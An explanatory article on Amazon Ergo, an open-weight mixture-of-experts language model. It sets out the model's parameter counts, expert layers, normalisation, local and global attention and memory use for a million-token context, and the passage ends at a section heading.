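# Amazon Ergo, the open-weight language model released in December 2026

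## What Amazon released, and why two different sizes are quoted

Amazon Ergo is a large language model for software engineering and long business tasks. An in-house team, Amazon Frontier Model Research (FMR), built it. Amazon announced the model on 1 December 2026 at re:Invent, the annual Las Vegas conference of its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and let anyone download it the same day. Hugging Face, the website where people download the model, lists its size as 598 billion parameters, while Amazon gives 1.1 trillion. Both figures describe the same model, and they differ because of how the files store its parameters.

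A large language model is a program that continues text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and puts these lists through a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine these probabilities for a given text. Training adjusts them in small steps on a very large body of example text until the predictions are good, and then they stay fixed.

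Ergo is an open-weight model, meaning Amazon has published its parameters. The parameters are on Hugging Face under the organisation name Amazon-FMR, along with the few lines of code needed to load the model. Amazon labels it there as a model for generating English text and for coding. Open-weight models usually come without their training data or training code, so people who download one can run and modify it but cannot reproduce its training. People can use a closed model only through its maker's service or a licensed host.

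People who do not want to run Ergo themselves can use it through two Amazon services listed in Millward (2026), *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Amazon Bedrock provides access to AI models and charges per token. Kiro is a programming environment in which AI does much of the work. Kiro's *Move beyond AI coding to agentic engineering* describes how the tool turns a request into written requirements, a design and a sequence of tasks, and then carries out the tasks. Other companies also host Ergo, which they could not do with a closed model unless its maker agreed. By 3 December, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed*, from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, counted nine companies that offered Ergo, one of them for less than Amazon charges.

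"Having access to the model weights puts you in control of AI," said Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's AI models and chips, in the keynote (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). With the weights, a company can keep its data on its own machines and fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on its own examples. Amazon wrote a licence for Ergo that sets conditions on this use.

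### Whether Ergo is Amazon's first open-weight model

Amazon had released open-weight models before Ergo, so calling Ergo its first, as much of the press coverage did, is not literally correct. In 2023 Amazon put LightGPT, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on Hugging Face for anyone to download. Its engineers made LightGPT by taking GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had released two years earlier, and training it further to follow instructions. In 2024 Amazon researchers released Chronos, a family of models that forecast series of numbers, such as sales or electricity demand. They trained Chronos from scratch, using a design based on language models, but the largest of the first versions had 710 million parameters, and Chronos cannot hold a conversation or write a program.

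Whether Ergo is Amazon's "first" therefore depends on how the claim is worded. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) calls it the "first internally developed open-weight AI model", but Chronos is a counterexample. TrustList's software directory entry, *Ergo*, calls it the company's "first open-weights language model", which is wrong if one counts LightGPT, a model that Amazon adapted but did not originate. Gillin's *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026) is more careful, calling Ergo the first "built from scratch" and noting that Bedrock already carried more than 100 open-weight models.

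Before Ergo, Amazon had never published the weights of a general-purpose language model that it had built itself to compete with the leading ones. Its previous general-purpose family, Nova, was closed (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*). Ergo also has more than 180 times as many parameters as LightGPT.

### What goes in and what comes out

Ergo takes text as input and produces text. It does not accept images, screenshots or diagrams, according to TrustList, whose entry restates Amazon's announcement and the documentation on Hugging Face. This limits its use as a programming model, because a developer who wants Ergo to fix a badly laid-out web page cannot show it a screenshot and has to supply the code and a description of what looks wrong.

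The context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, is 1,048,576 (2^20) tokens, which most reports round to a million. By the usual rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the window holds about 790,000 words of ordinary prose. The rule doesn't apply to program code, because punctuation, indentation and invented names use up tokens quickly. A single answer can run to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. At the 400 tokens per second that Amazon gives for Bedrock, an answer of that length would take a little over five minutes.

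These are the model's limits, and a host may offer less. Featherless, one of the nine companies in *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed*, served Ergo with a 262,000-token window, a quarter of the full length.

The long context window matters mostly for agents, since few people will paste a million tokens into a chat. Amazon designed Ergo as an agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools. Given a task, the model writes out an action, such as a command to open a file or run a test. Ordinary software executes the command and appends the result to the text so far. The model then processes the longer text and writes the next action, repeating this until it writes that the task is complete. Every file it opens and every error message it receives takes up room in the context window, and a long task can fill much of it. Speed also matters because, as Gillin observes, an agent may generate large amounts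 of text and code over many steps before anyone sees a result.

Amazon (2026) gives a small example in its announcement. From a 31-word prompt and no further human help, Ergo wrote a web page where a visitor can play chess against the computer. The program handles the rules that are harder to program (castling, en passant, promotion, draws by repetition) and passes perft, a standard test that counts every legal sequence of moves up to a given length and compares the total with known values. From the opening position there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three. A program that gets castling or en passant wrong will produce a wrong total once the sequences are long enough and the test positions well chosen, so an exact match is good evidence that the rules are right. The example is weaker evidence of Ergo's general ability, because Amazon picked it and the training text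 probably contained many chess programs, which are common in public code.

### 1.1 trillion or 598 billion

Millward reports that only 55 billion of Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters, or 5 per cent, are active for each token. Ergo is a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so Ergo needs about 110 billion operations per token, compared with 2.2 trillion for a model that used all 1.1 trillion parameters.

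The design reduces the arithmetic for each token but not the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts and the computer must keep all of them loaded. It also doesn't make Ergo equal to a model that uses all 1.1 trillion parameters on each token. Mixture-of-experts models generally perform somewhat worse than a model of the same total size that uses all its parameters, but far better than one with only as many parameters as they use per token.

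The 598 billion on Hugging Face is far below Amazon's figure and is neither the total nor the active parameter count. The files show that Amazon nevertheless released the full model it advertises, not a smaller version. Besides the compressed version, Amazon offers the weights in BF16, a format that uses exactly two bytes per parameter. TrustList gives the size of the BF16 version as 2.22 terabytes, which works out to 1.11 trillion parameters.

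The explanation is the compressed version's number format, MXFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns, which in this format represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. These values alone would not be enough, because one group of weights may be a thousand times smaller than another. MXFP4 therefore divides the weights into blocks of 32 and multiplies all the weights in each block by a shared 8-bit number called a scale. If the scale is 1/64, a stored 3 means 3/64, or about 0.047.

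The smallest unit a computer normally addresses is the 8-bit byte, so files usually pack two 4-bit weights into each byte. A block of 32 weights then takes 16 bytes, plus one for its scale. Software that counts the numbers in the file without unpacking them finds 17 where the model has 32 parameters.

The full sum is calculated from the format using rounded inputs. These are about 1,082.5 billion for the expert weights, which Ergo stores in MXFP4, and about 23 billion for the rest of the model, which stays unpacked.

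| Part of the model | Parameters (billions) | How the file stores it | Stored entries (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert weights | 1,082.5 | two to a byte | 541.3 |
| Scales for those weights | none | one byte per 32 weights | 33.8 |
| All other parameters | 23 | one entry each | 23 |
| Total | 1,105.5 | | 598.1 |

The left-hand total is Amazon's 1.1 trillion, and the right-hand total is Hugging Face's 598 billion. Hugging Face counts stored entries and labels them parameters.

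The total can also be estimated from the file size without using Amazon's figure, which is a useful check because a sum with two estimated inputs can be made to fit. The MXFP4 version takes up 626 gigabytes and has 598 billion entries. If each packed pair of weights and each scale takes one byte, and each unpacked parameter takes two, the 28 billion extra bytes correspond to 28 billion unpacked parameters. The other 570 billion entries are packed weights and their scales. There are 17 entries for every 32 weights, so these entries represent 1,073 billion weights, which brings the total to 1,101 billion parameters. The table has 23 billion unpacked parameters rather than 28 billion, possibly because the file stores some numbers in a format longer than two bytes. The two totals agree to within half a per cent.

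Hugging Face's own pages also suggest that it counts containers rather than the weights packed inside them. Amazon's page for Ergo carries the tags "mxfp4", a 4-bit format, and "8-bit precision", which is consistent with a file that stores 4-bit weights in 8-bit containers. The site also lists 655 million parameters for a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model that has about 1.2 billion. This shortfall has the same cause as Ergo's, but its size differs because the Llama copy uses 32-bit containers that each hold eight weights, and leaves part of the model unpacked.

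The mislabelling matters to anyone who compares models by their listings. The same counting method is correct for a model whose file has a separate entry for each parameter. Ergo would look the same size as such a model with 600 billion parameters, when it is nearly twice as large.

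## How the expert layers work

About 98 per cent of Ergo's parameters belong to its experts, and each token uses only about one in 32 of those. *深拆 Amazon Ergo* (郑, 2026), a technical article for the Chinese news site Leiphone, describes the layers' design. It is a secondary account, but its parameter totals very closely match the dimensions it gives. TrustList's *Ergo launch* gives the same numbers of experts.

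### The path of one token

Ergo's vocabulary contains 262,144 tokens, and the model holds a list of 8,192 numbers for each of them. To process a token, software looks up its list. The list then goes through 64 layers in order, each of which changes it a little, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final version. Researchers call this changing list the residual stream, and its length, 8,192, is the model's width.

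Within a layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. In Ergo's first layer, this is one ordinary network, and every token uses all of it. Each of the other 63 layers instead has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, and every token goes through the shared expert and eight of the routed ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, has the same numbers of routed, active and shared experts.

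Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, although the name suggests specialists of that kind. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), a paper from Mistral AI, reports no obvious pattern by topic in which experts the company's own model used, but a clearer pattern by syntax.

A small learned component called the router selects the experts for each token, and the layer then combines their weighted outputs, as Wojdyla explains in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (2026). Ergo's router has a list of 8,192 parameters for each expert. It multiplies the token's list by the expert's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a single number, *z*. The sigmoid function turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

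score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The layer keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each score by the sum of the eight, so the resulting weights add to one. If the top scores were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, their sum would be 4, and the first expert would get a weight of 0.225.

Many earlier models used the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e^*z*. Softmax and the sigmoid both rise with *z*, so both give the same eight experts for the same values, but the weights can be very different. For example, if two selected experts have *z* values of 4 and 2, softmax would give the first 7.4 times the weight of the second. In Ergo, their sigmoid scores are 0.98 and 0.88, so the first gets only 1.1 times the weight. The sigmoid therefore tends to spread the weight more evenly among high-scoring experts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026)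 describes the same kind of routing in an American open-weight model with 400 billion parameters.

Choosing eight experts out of 256 allows about 410 trillion combinations, but the router is useful only if training spreads tokens reasonably evenly across the experts. If most tokens go to the same few experts, the rest learn little, and the machines that hold the busiest experts delay all the others. With a perfectly even spread, each of Ergo's routed experts would process one token in 32. Developers correct uneven spreads in different ways. Wojdyla describes a training run for a 535-billion-parameter model in which each expert had a fixed capacity and the software dropped 3.4 per cent of token assignments. Arcee developed a new balancing method for Trinity Large.

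### Inside an expert

Each expert has two tables of parameters, or matrices. For a token's list *x*, it computes

E(*x*) = W_down · (ReLU(W_up · *x*))²

The first matrix, W_up, turns the token's list of 8,192 numbers into a new set of numbers, each measuring how well the list matches one learned pattern. ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. The expert then squares the results, so matches of −2, 1 and 3 become 0, 1 and 9. W_down turns these squares back into a list of 8,192 numbers.

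The number of patterns per expert follows from 郑's totals. The 63 × 256 = 16,128 routed experts have about 1,082.5 billion parameters in total, or 67.1 million each. Two matrices that connect 8,192 numbers with 4,096 have 2 × 8,192 × 4,096 = 67,108,864 parameters, so each expert has 4,096 patterns. Across all the experts, these matrices have 1,082.3 billion parameters. Another 8,192 learned scale factors per expert, part of the normalisation step that follows it, would bring the total to the published 1,082.5 billion.

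Most large language models use a gated network called SwiGLU instead:

E(*x*) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · *x*) × (W_up · *x*))

SiLU(*z*) is *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)), a smoothed version of ReLU. The × multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The extra matrix, W_gate, lets one set of measurements control how much of another gets through.

Ergo's experts have no gate, so they don't need the third matrix that a gated expert has. With a gate, an expert with 4,096 patterns would have 100.7 million parameters instead of 67.1 million, and the routed experts would add 50.7 billion active parameters per token instead of 33.8 billion. A fair comparison uses experts with the same number of parameters, and a gated expert with 67.1 million would have only about 2,730 patterns.

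Researchers test such choices with ablations, in which they train otherwise similar models with and without a component and compare the results. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) compared networks with equal numbers of parameters and found that gated ones predicted text better than those with ReLU, a result that helped make gating standard. The paper did not test squared ReLU. A year later, David So and colleagues at Google ran an automated search for better designs, and squaring the ReLU was among the most useful changes it found (*Primer*, 2021).

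Ergo's expert is equivalent to a gated network that uses ReLU in its gate and has identical W_gate and W_up matrices. Such a network multiplies ReLU(*z*) by *z*, which is the same as squaring ReLU(*z*). Requiring the two matrices to be equal makes the expert less flexible but leaves room for more patterns.

These experiments used models with about two billion parameters or fewer, and none had hundreds of experts. They make Ergo's choice reasonable but don't show that it is better at Ergo's size. NVIDIA had already trained a 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4, with squared ReLU in 2024, which is evidence that the function works in large models but not that it beats SwiGLU there.

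Squaring can make an expert's output too large, because doubling every number in *x* quadruples every number in E(*x*). Gated networks also multiply two numbers that grow with the input, so they have a similar problem, although 郑 presents it as a drawback of squaring. But a gate may multiply a large number by a small one, whereas squaring always multiplies it by itself. A few very strong matches can therefore make the output of one of Ergo's experts much larger than that of the others.

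### Why each expert's output is normalised first

An expert's influence on the combined result depends on the router's weight and the size of the expert's output. Ergo controls that size with RMSNorm, which divides a list of numbers by its root mean square (the square root of the average of the squared entries) and then applies learned scale factors. Each expert has its own RMSNorm, which Ergo applies before the router's weight.

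A small example, which leaves out the learned scale factors, shows why the order matters. Suppose a token uses two experts that each produce only two numbers. Expert A has a weight of 0.8 and produces (1, −1), which has a root mean square of 1. Expert B has a weight of 0.2 and produces (20, 20), which has a root mean square of 20.

| Method | A contributes | B contributes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
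| No normalisation | (0.8, −0.8) | (4, 4) | (4.8, 3.2) |
| Normalise, then weight (Ergo) | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.2, 0.2) | (1.0, −0.6) |
| Weight, then normalise | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

Without normalisation, B contributes five times as much as A, although it has a quarter of A's weight. The second number in the sum also has the wrong sign. Normalising only the sum wouldn't fix this, because (4.8, 3.2) would become about (1.18, 0.78), which still points mostly in B's direction.

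Weighting first and normalising afterwards fails for another reason. Dividing a list by its own size removes any factor that multiplies the whole list, so 0.8 × (1, −1) becomes (1, −1). The router's weights would therefore cancel almost completely, and the router would determine only which experts a token uses, not how much each one counts. 郑 understates this, writing only that this order could weaken the weights' effect.

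The normalisation also prevents squaring from making the whole output enormous. When the input doubles, the raw output quadruples, but the division removes the factor of four. Squaring still changes the proportions within an expert, since matches of 3 and 1 count as 9 and 1.

Normalising each expert's output has two drawbacks. When a token matches hardly any of an expert's patterns, the raw output is close to zero, and in most models that expert would add almost nothing. In Ergo, the division scales this output up to normal size, and only a low router weight can keep it small. The learned scale factors can't correct for this because they are the same for every token. The design also needed new GPU code, since the existing code for SwiGLU experts had no step for normalising each expert's output.

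It is uncertain how much Ergo gains from all this. 郑 justifies the per-expert normalisation by reasoning about output sizes and cites no ablation. DeepSeek-V3, also a large mixture of experts, trained successfully without it. Training can shrink an expert's W_down or lower its router scores until the sizes are about right. The argument for Ergo's method is that training no longer has to find that balance, which should help most early on, when the experts and the router are both changing quickly.

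### The shared expert

The shared experts have the same two-matrix design with squared ReLU. There are 63 of them, with about 8.5 billion parameters in total, or 134 million each. Each is twice the size of a routed expert and has 8,192 patterns. Some processing is useful for almost any token, and without a shared expert, many routed experts would each have to learn it separately.

A shared expert is mathematically equivalent to an expert that every token selects. *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), from vLLM, the open-source project for running language models, describes how engineers applied this to another model, MiniMax M3. The model's software originally ran the gated shared expert as a separate network, then added its output to that of the routed experts. The engineers put the shared expert in the same table as the routed experts and had every token select it, so the software could process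 them all together.

Published ablations disagree about whether a shared expert helps. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) switched off the shared expert in a trained model and used one more routed expert in its place, which raised the model's prediction error from 1.81 to 2.41 on the paper's measure. But the model had learned to depend on its shared expert, so some damage was inevitable. *OLMoE* (2024) made a more direct comparison by training models with and without a shared expert. The model with one did slightly worse, and the final design left it out. Both papers tested models far smaller than Ergo, and neither result settles whether a shared expert helps a model with 256 routed experts in each layer.

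### Keeping a 64-layer network stable

Each layer changes the residual stream twice, once after the attention block and once after the feed-forward block, for a total of 128 changes. In the simplest design, the model adds each block's output to the stream. If the stream started with a typical size of 1, each output had the same typical size, and all of them were unrelated to one another, the stream would grow to about √129, or 11.4, after the last block. Late blocks would then have relatively little effect, and a single block with an unusually large output could disturb everything after it.

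Ergo applies RMSNorm both before and after each block, which is called sandwich norm. The first normalisation gives the block an input of predictable size, and the second limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. Many models have only the first. Jeonghoon Kim and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Peri-LN* (2025), in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, and found that normalising on both sides made the stream grow more evenly and training more stable. Sandwich norm has the most direct experimental support of Ergo's stability measures. Arcee's Trinity Large also uses a version of it.

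Ergo also mixes each block's output into the stream instead of simply adding it. Each of the 8,192 positions in the list has a learned gate, *g*, which sets the proportions of old and new. 郑 describes the mixing weights as variance-preserving, which usually means

new value = √(1 − *g*²) × old value + *g* × block output

With *g* at 0.2, the model keeps 0.98 of the old value and adds 0.2 of the block's output. The squares of these two weights add to 1, so if the old value and the output both have a typical size of 1 and are unrelated, the result also has a typical size of 1. The normalisation after each block helps make the assumption about size realistic. The assumption that they are unrelated is weaker. If both were exactly 1, the result would be 1.18.

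This mixing makes old information fade. After 128 steps, 7 per cent of the original value would remain if *g* were 0.2, and 53 per cent if *g* were 0.1. Because every position has its own gate, training can keep some positions almost unchanged through the whole model while others change quickly.

In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), Kaiming He and colleagues found evidence against gating the stream, though in a different kind of model, a 110-layer image classifier. They tried several ways of scaling or gating the running signal, and all of them had higher error than plain addition. They attributed this to the same repeated multiplication that causes the fading. Ergo's gates differ in form from theirs, and Ergo has normalisation steps that their network lacked, so the result may not carry over. 郑 does not compare Ergo with and without its gates.

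The third measure is to keep the residual stream in FP32, a 32-bit number format, while attention and the shared experts use weights in the 16-bit format BF16. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 again after rounding. Doing this 128 times would still give 1 instead of 1.384. In FP32 the gap is about 0.0000001, so these small additions are not lost. The extra memory is minor, since the stream takes 32 kilobytes per token instead of 16. 郑 does not report how much accuracy Ergo would lose with a 16-bit stream.

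### How the active parameters add up to 55 billion

The dimensions of the layers are enough to check Amazon's figure for the parameters that work on each token.

| Part | Calculation | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 8 × 63 × 67.1 million | 33.8 |
| Shared experts | 63 × 134.2 million | 8.5 |
| Attention | total for all 64 layers | 9.7 |
| Output layer | 262,144 × 8,192 | 2.1 |
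| Routers | 63 × 256 × 8,192 | 0.1 |
| Total without the first layer's network | | 54.2 |

The output layer is the matrix that turns the final list into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The table of starting lists is just as large, but the model looks up only one row of it for each token. Amazon evidently leaves this table out of the total, because including it would push the figure above 56 billion.

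The remaining parameters are in the first layer's ordinary feed-forward network. 郑 does not give its size, but any size from about 0.3 to 1.3 billion parameters would bring the total to 55 billion after rounding. One natural choice would be to make it as wide as the eight routed experts and the shared expert combined, with 8 × 4,096 + 8,192 = 40,960 patterns. That would give it 0.67 billion parameters and bring the model's total to 54.9 billion.

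About 21 billion of the 55 billion active parameters are used for every token, whichever experts the router selects. Halving the number of routed experts from eight to four would therefore cut the active parameters by less than a third, to about 38 billion.

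## How the model reads a million tokens

Ergo's active parameters need about 110 billion operations per token, whether the token is the tenth in a text or the millionth. Attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into each token's list, adds more operations as the text gets longer. Ergo limits this extra computation by using the whole text in only 16 of its 64 layers, according to 郑.

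### Attention and the KV cache

If a sentence begins "Maria lent Tom her car because she", the model can continue it well only if the list for "she" contains something about Maria. Attention multiplies each token's list by learned matrices to produce three shorter lists, called the query, key and value. Queries and keys determine which tokens are relevant to which, and the value holds the information a token passes on.

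For the current token, the layer computes a score for every token *j* so far, including the current one:

score_*j* = (*q* · *k_j*) / √*d*

Here *q* is the current token's query, *k_j* is the key of token *j*, and *d* is the number of entries in each. Softmax turns the scores into numbers that add to 1, and the result is the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. If the only tokens were "Maria", "Tom" and "car", with scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the result would be mostly Maria's value.

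Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Every head has its own query matrix, so one may link pronouns to names while another links closing brackets to their opening brackets. Ergo has 64 query heads in each layer.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. Software therefore computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for every new token. Queries need no storage, because each is used only for its own token.

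In ordinary attention, every new token adds the same amount to the cache. Doubling the length of a text therefore doubles the memory the cache takes and the attention arithmetic for the next token, and roughly quadruples the attention arithmetic for the whole text. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026) describes attention as the most resource-intensive part of running a model once the text reaches hundreds of thousands of tokens.

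### Local and global layers

Three of every four layers in Ergo use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent 512 tokens. That is about 380 words of English, or perhaps 50 lines of code. The fourth uses global attention, which covers everything in the context window. The model has 48 sliding-window layers and 16 global ones.

When a token drops out of the 512-token window, the local layers no longer need its key and value, and the software can delete them. After the first 512 tokens, the local layers' memory use and computation per token therefore stay constant however long the text becomes.

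The global layers still need a lot of computation when the text is long. For each earlier token, a global layer does 32,768 operations, half for the scores and half for the weighted average. With 16 such layers, attention needs as much arithmetic as all of Ergo's active parameters once the text reaches about 210,000 tokens. At the end of a full window, it needs about 550 billion operations per token, five times as much as the parameters. If all 64 layers were global, attention would need more arithmetic than the parameters after about 52,000 tokens.

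郑 describes the local layers as handling recent code and tool results, and the global layers as connecting files and recalling earlier instructions. This is a reasonable guess based on what each type of layer can reach, but training determines what the layers do, and the article cites no measurements of their behavior.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

In the original form of attention, each query head has its own keys and values. Ergo uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. Each layer has eight key-value heads, each shared by eight query heads, which makes the cache one-eighth as large. Query heads in the same group can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ, but the model stores fewer distinct keys and values for each token.

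The loss appears to be small. Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google tested the same grouping, 64 query heads with eight key-value heads, in *GQA* (2023). When they converted an existing model, T5-XXL, its average score on summarisation, translation and question answering fell from 47.2 to 47.1. That model was much smaller than Ergo and the test texts were short, so the result is weaker evidence about texts of a million tokens.

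### How much memory the cache needs

The size of the cache depends on how many numbers each key and value contains. 郑 does not give this figure, but the published parameter count suggests it is 128. With heads of that size, the query and output matrices in each layer are 8,192 by 8,192, and the key and value matrices are 8,192 by 1,024. Together these matrices have 151 million parameters per layer, or 9.66 billion across 64 layers, which matches the reported 9.7 billion.

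Ergo stores the global layers' keys and values in FP8, an 8-bit format that takes one byte per number. For one token in one global layer, the cache needs

8 heads × 2 lists × 128 numbers × 1 byte = 2,048 bytes, or 2 KiB

The 16 global layers need 32 KiB per token, or 32 GiB (about 34 gigabytes) for the full window of 1,048,576 tokens. The 48 local layers each hold 512 tokens at 2 KiB per token, which adds only 48 MiB.

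| Design, with 8-bit storage | Layers that keep the whole text | Key-value heads per layer | Cache for a full window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers global, no sharing | 64 | 64 | 1,024 GiB |
| All layers global, shared heads | 64 | 8 | 128 GiB |
| Ergo | 16 | 8 | 32 GiB, plus 48 MiB |

The 48 MiB figure for the local layers may be too low. 郑 mentions 8-bit storage for the global layers and for five extra layers that draft tokens to speed up generation, but not for the local layers. If they use 16 bits, the local layers need 96 MiB, which is still negligible. The sum also leaves out the five drafting layers, whose size is not in the article.

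Everyone who uses the same copy of Ergo shares its compressed weights, which take up 626 gigabytes, but each conversation needs its own cache. At 32 GiB each, the caches for about 18 full-length conversations would take as much memory as the weights. If the model had 64 global layers, fewer than five conversations would take that much. A host can also save memory by offering a shorter window, such as Featherless's quarter-length window, which needs at most 8 GiB per conversation.

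### Why the global layers have no position signal

Attention as described so far ignores word order. If the earlier key-value pairs were in a different order, the weighted average would be the same. Most models therefore add information about position, but Ergo does so only in its local layers.

The local layers use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which treats the 128 numbers in a query or key as 64 pairs, and each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. Before computing the scores, the layer turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by *θ* per token, the angle between the arrows of a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* changes by (*m* − *n*)*θ*. The tokens' positions therefore affect the score only through the distance between them.

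The pairs turn at different speeds. In the original version of RoPE, with heads of this size, the fastest pair turns by about 57 degrees per token, and the slowest takes some 54,000 tokens to complete a circle. When a text is much longer than those used in training, the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training, and the scores become unreliable. Developers often deal with this by slowing the rotation and training further on long texts, but slower rotation makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart.

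Ergo's local layers avoid the problem because two tokens in the window are never more than 511 positions apart. The global layers avoid it by using no position encoding (NoPE), so their scores depend only on the contents of the queries and keys. A matching line of code can therefore score as highly from 900,000 tokens back as from 1,000.

The global layers still have some information about order, because the local layers have already mixed details of each token's neighbours into its list of numbers. A global layer can also compute a token's position, since a head that spreads its weight evenly over *t* tokens gives the first one a weight of 1/*t*. But this signal is very faint late in a long text, because 1/900,000 and 1/900,100 are almost the same.

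In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues trained small models with different position methods on tasks such as addition, then tested them on longer examples. NoPE did better than RoPE. Bowen Yang and colleagues at the AI company Cohere built a model closer to Ergo, alternating three local RoPE layers with one global NoPE layer (*Rope to Nope and Back Again*, 2025). It did better on long texts than a conventional model that used RoPE throughout, and about as well on short ones. Its local window was 4,096 tokens, eight times the length of Ergo's.

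Ergo applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys in each head, which keeps the scores from becoming too large during training. But when Yang and colleagues tried this in the Cohere experiments, in a model with RoPE, the model became worse at retrieving facts from long texts.

A rough calculation shows how that could happen. After normalisation, and before any learned scaling, a score can't exceed √128, or about 11.3. Softmax gives a token with that score about 82,000 times the weight of one that scores 0. A perfect match would get 99 per cent of the weight among 511 irrelevant tokens that score 0, but only 7 per cent among a million. Learned scale factors can solve this by making the scores larger. Whether Ergo's scale factors are large enough for a million tokens has to be tested.

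### What the design gives up

Information can travel further than 512 tokens through the local layers, because each layer can pass on what the one before it collected. But even if all 48 local layers passed it on perfectly, it would move only about 24,500 tokens, just over 2 per cent of the full window. Anything more distant has to come through the 16 global layers.

Having only 16 global layers limits how many dependent lookups the model can make while processing one token. Suppose a function uses a setting from a second file, which takes its value from a third. The model must find the second file's text before it can find the third's, so the two lookups need different global layers. Sixteen is enough for most such chains, but the model also uses those layers to retrieve everything else from far back in the text. It can get around the limit by writing down an intermediate result, which puts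 that result in the recent text, and the next token then passes through all 64 layers again.

The missing position signal could matter more to a programming agent. An agent often opens a file, changes it and opens it again, which leaves two nearly identical versions in the context window. The agent needs the newer one, but a global layer may give both almost the same score. The surrounding text can help tell the versions apart, for example if a record of the edit appears between them.

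NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra makes a different compromise. It has 55 billion active parameters, the same as Ergo, but only 12 attention layers, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka explains. Another 48 layers use Mamba-2, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with every token. A Mamba-2 layer can retain something from the beginning of a text, but has to compress it. Ergo's local layers instead store a separate entry for each of the last 512 tokens and none for older ones.

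MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, a Chinese model from October 2026, uses an attention method called MSA, and vLLM's (2026) account of how to run it includes work on an indexer. An indexer is a small component that scores earlier tokens with little computation, so that full attention can skip most of them. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model with an indexer, each token attends to 2,048 selected tokens. This saves much arithmetic, but the model still has to store the whole text in every layer, since any token might be selected later. Ergo saves memory in three-quarters of its layers, and no indexer can exclude a relevant token from attention in its global layers.

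### Whether Ergo uses distant text well

A model can accept a million tokens and still make poor use of them. Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context* that earlier long-context models failed even at finding a single planted sentence, the "needle in a haystack" test. Like Ergo, Meta's Llama 4 Scout combined three layers of limited range with one global NoPE layer. Meta advertised a window of 10 million tokens in 2025, but the model did badly at 120,000 on a story-comprehension test from the fiction website Fiction.live. Its training may have been at fault rather than its attention layers, but the design did not guarantee good use of a long context.

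Mai and Attia's leaderboard uses five tests that are better than the single needle, with inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Two, from the RULER test set, hide the passages needed to answer a question among many others. Two more, from ∞Bench, require the model to answer questions about long texts or summarise them. The fifth, OpenAI-MRCR, would be especially informative for Ergo. In a long conversation, the user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about a particular animal, and the model has to reproduce, say, the third answer. Since the requests are identical, the model must keep track of their order, which is difficult for layers without a position signal.

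There is no known result for Ergo on any of these tests. Amazon's announcement reports 12 benchmarks, but none tests how well the model reads long texts. Ultra Long Horizon measures long tasks instead. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis used to include a long-document test, AA-LCR, in its main index, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists AA-LCR as a legacy evaluation. A good score on the current index would therefore be weak evidence that Ergo reads long texts well.

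Ergo's results on programming tasks are some indirect evidence that it uses distant text well, because long tasks produce long texts. But Amazon did not give the length of those texts in its announcement, and an agent that loses track of a file can open it again. That brings the file back within reach of the local layers, so an agent can finish a long task without using distant text well.

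## What is known about how Ergo was trained

Ergo's training went almost exactly as Amazon had predicted from smaller models, according to 郑. Amazon reports that the training used computing power far more efficiently than that of Kimi K2, a 2025 open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon does not appear to have said what text Ergo was trained on, how much text was used or how much computation the training took.

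Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token. The resulting base model can continue a document but is poor at following instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent. 郑's figures are all for pretraining.

### Predicting the loss of the full model

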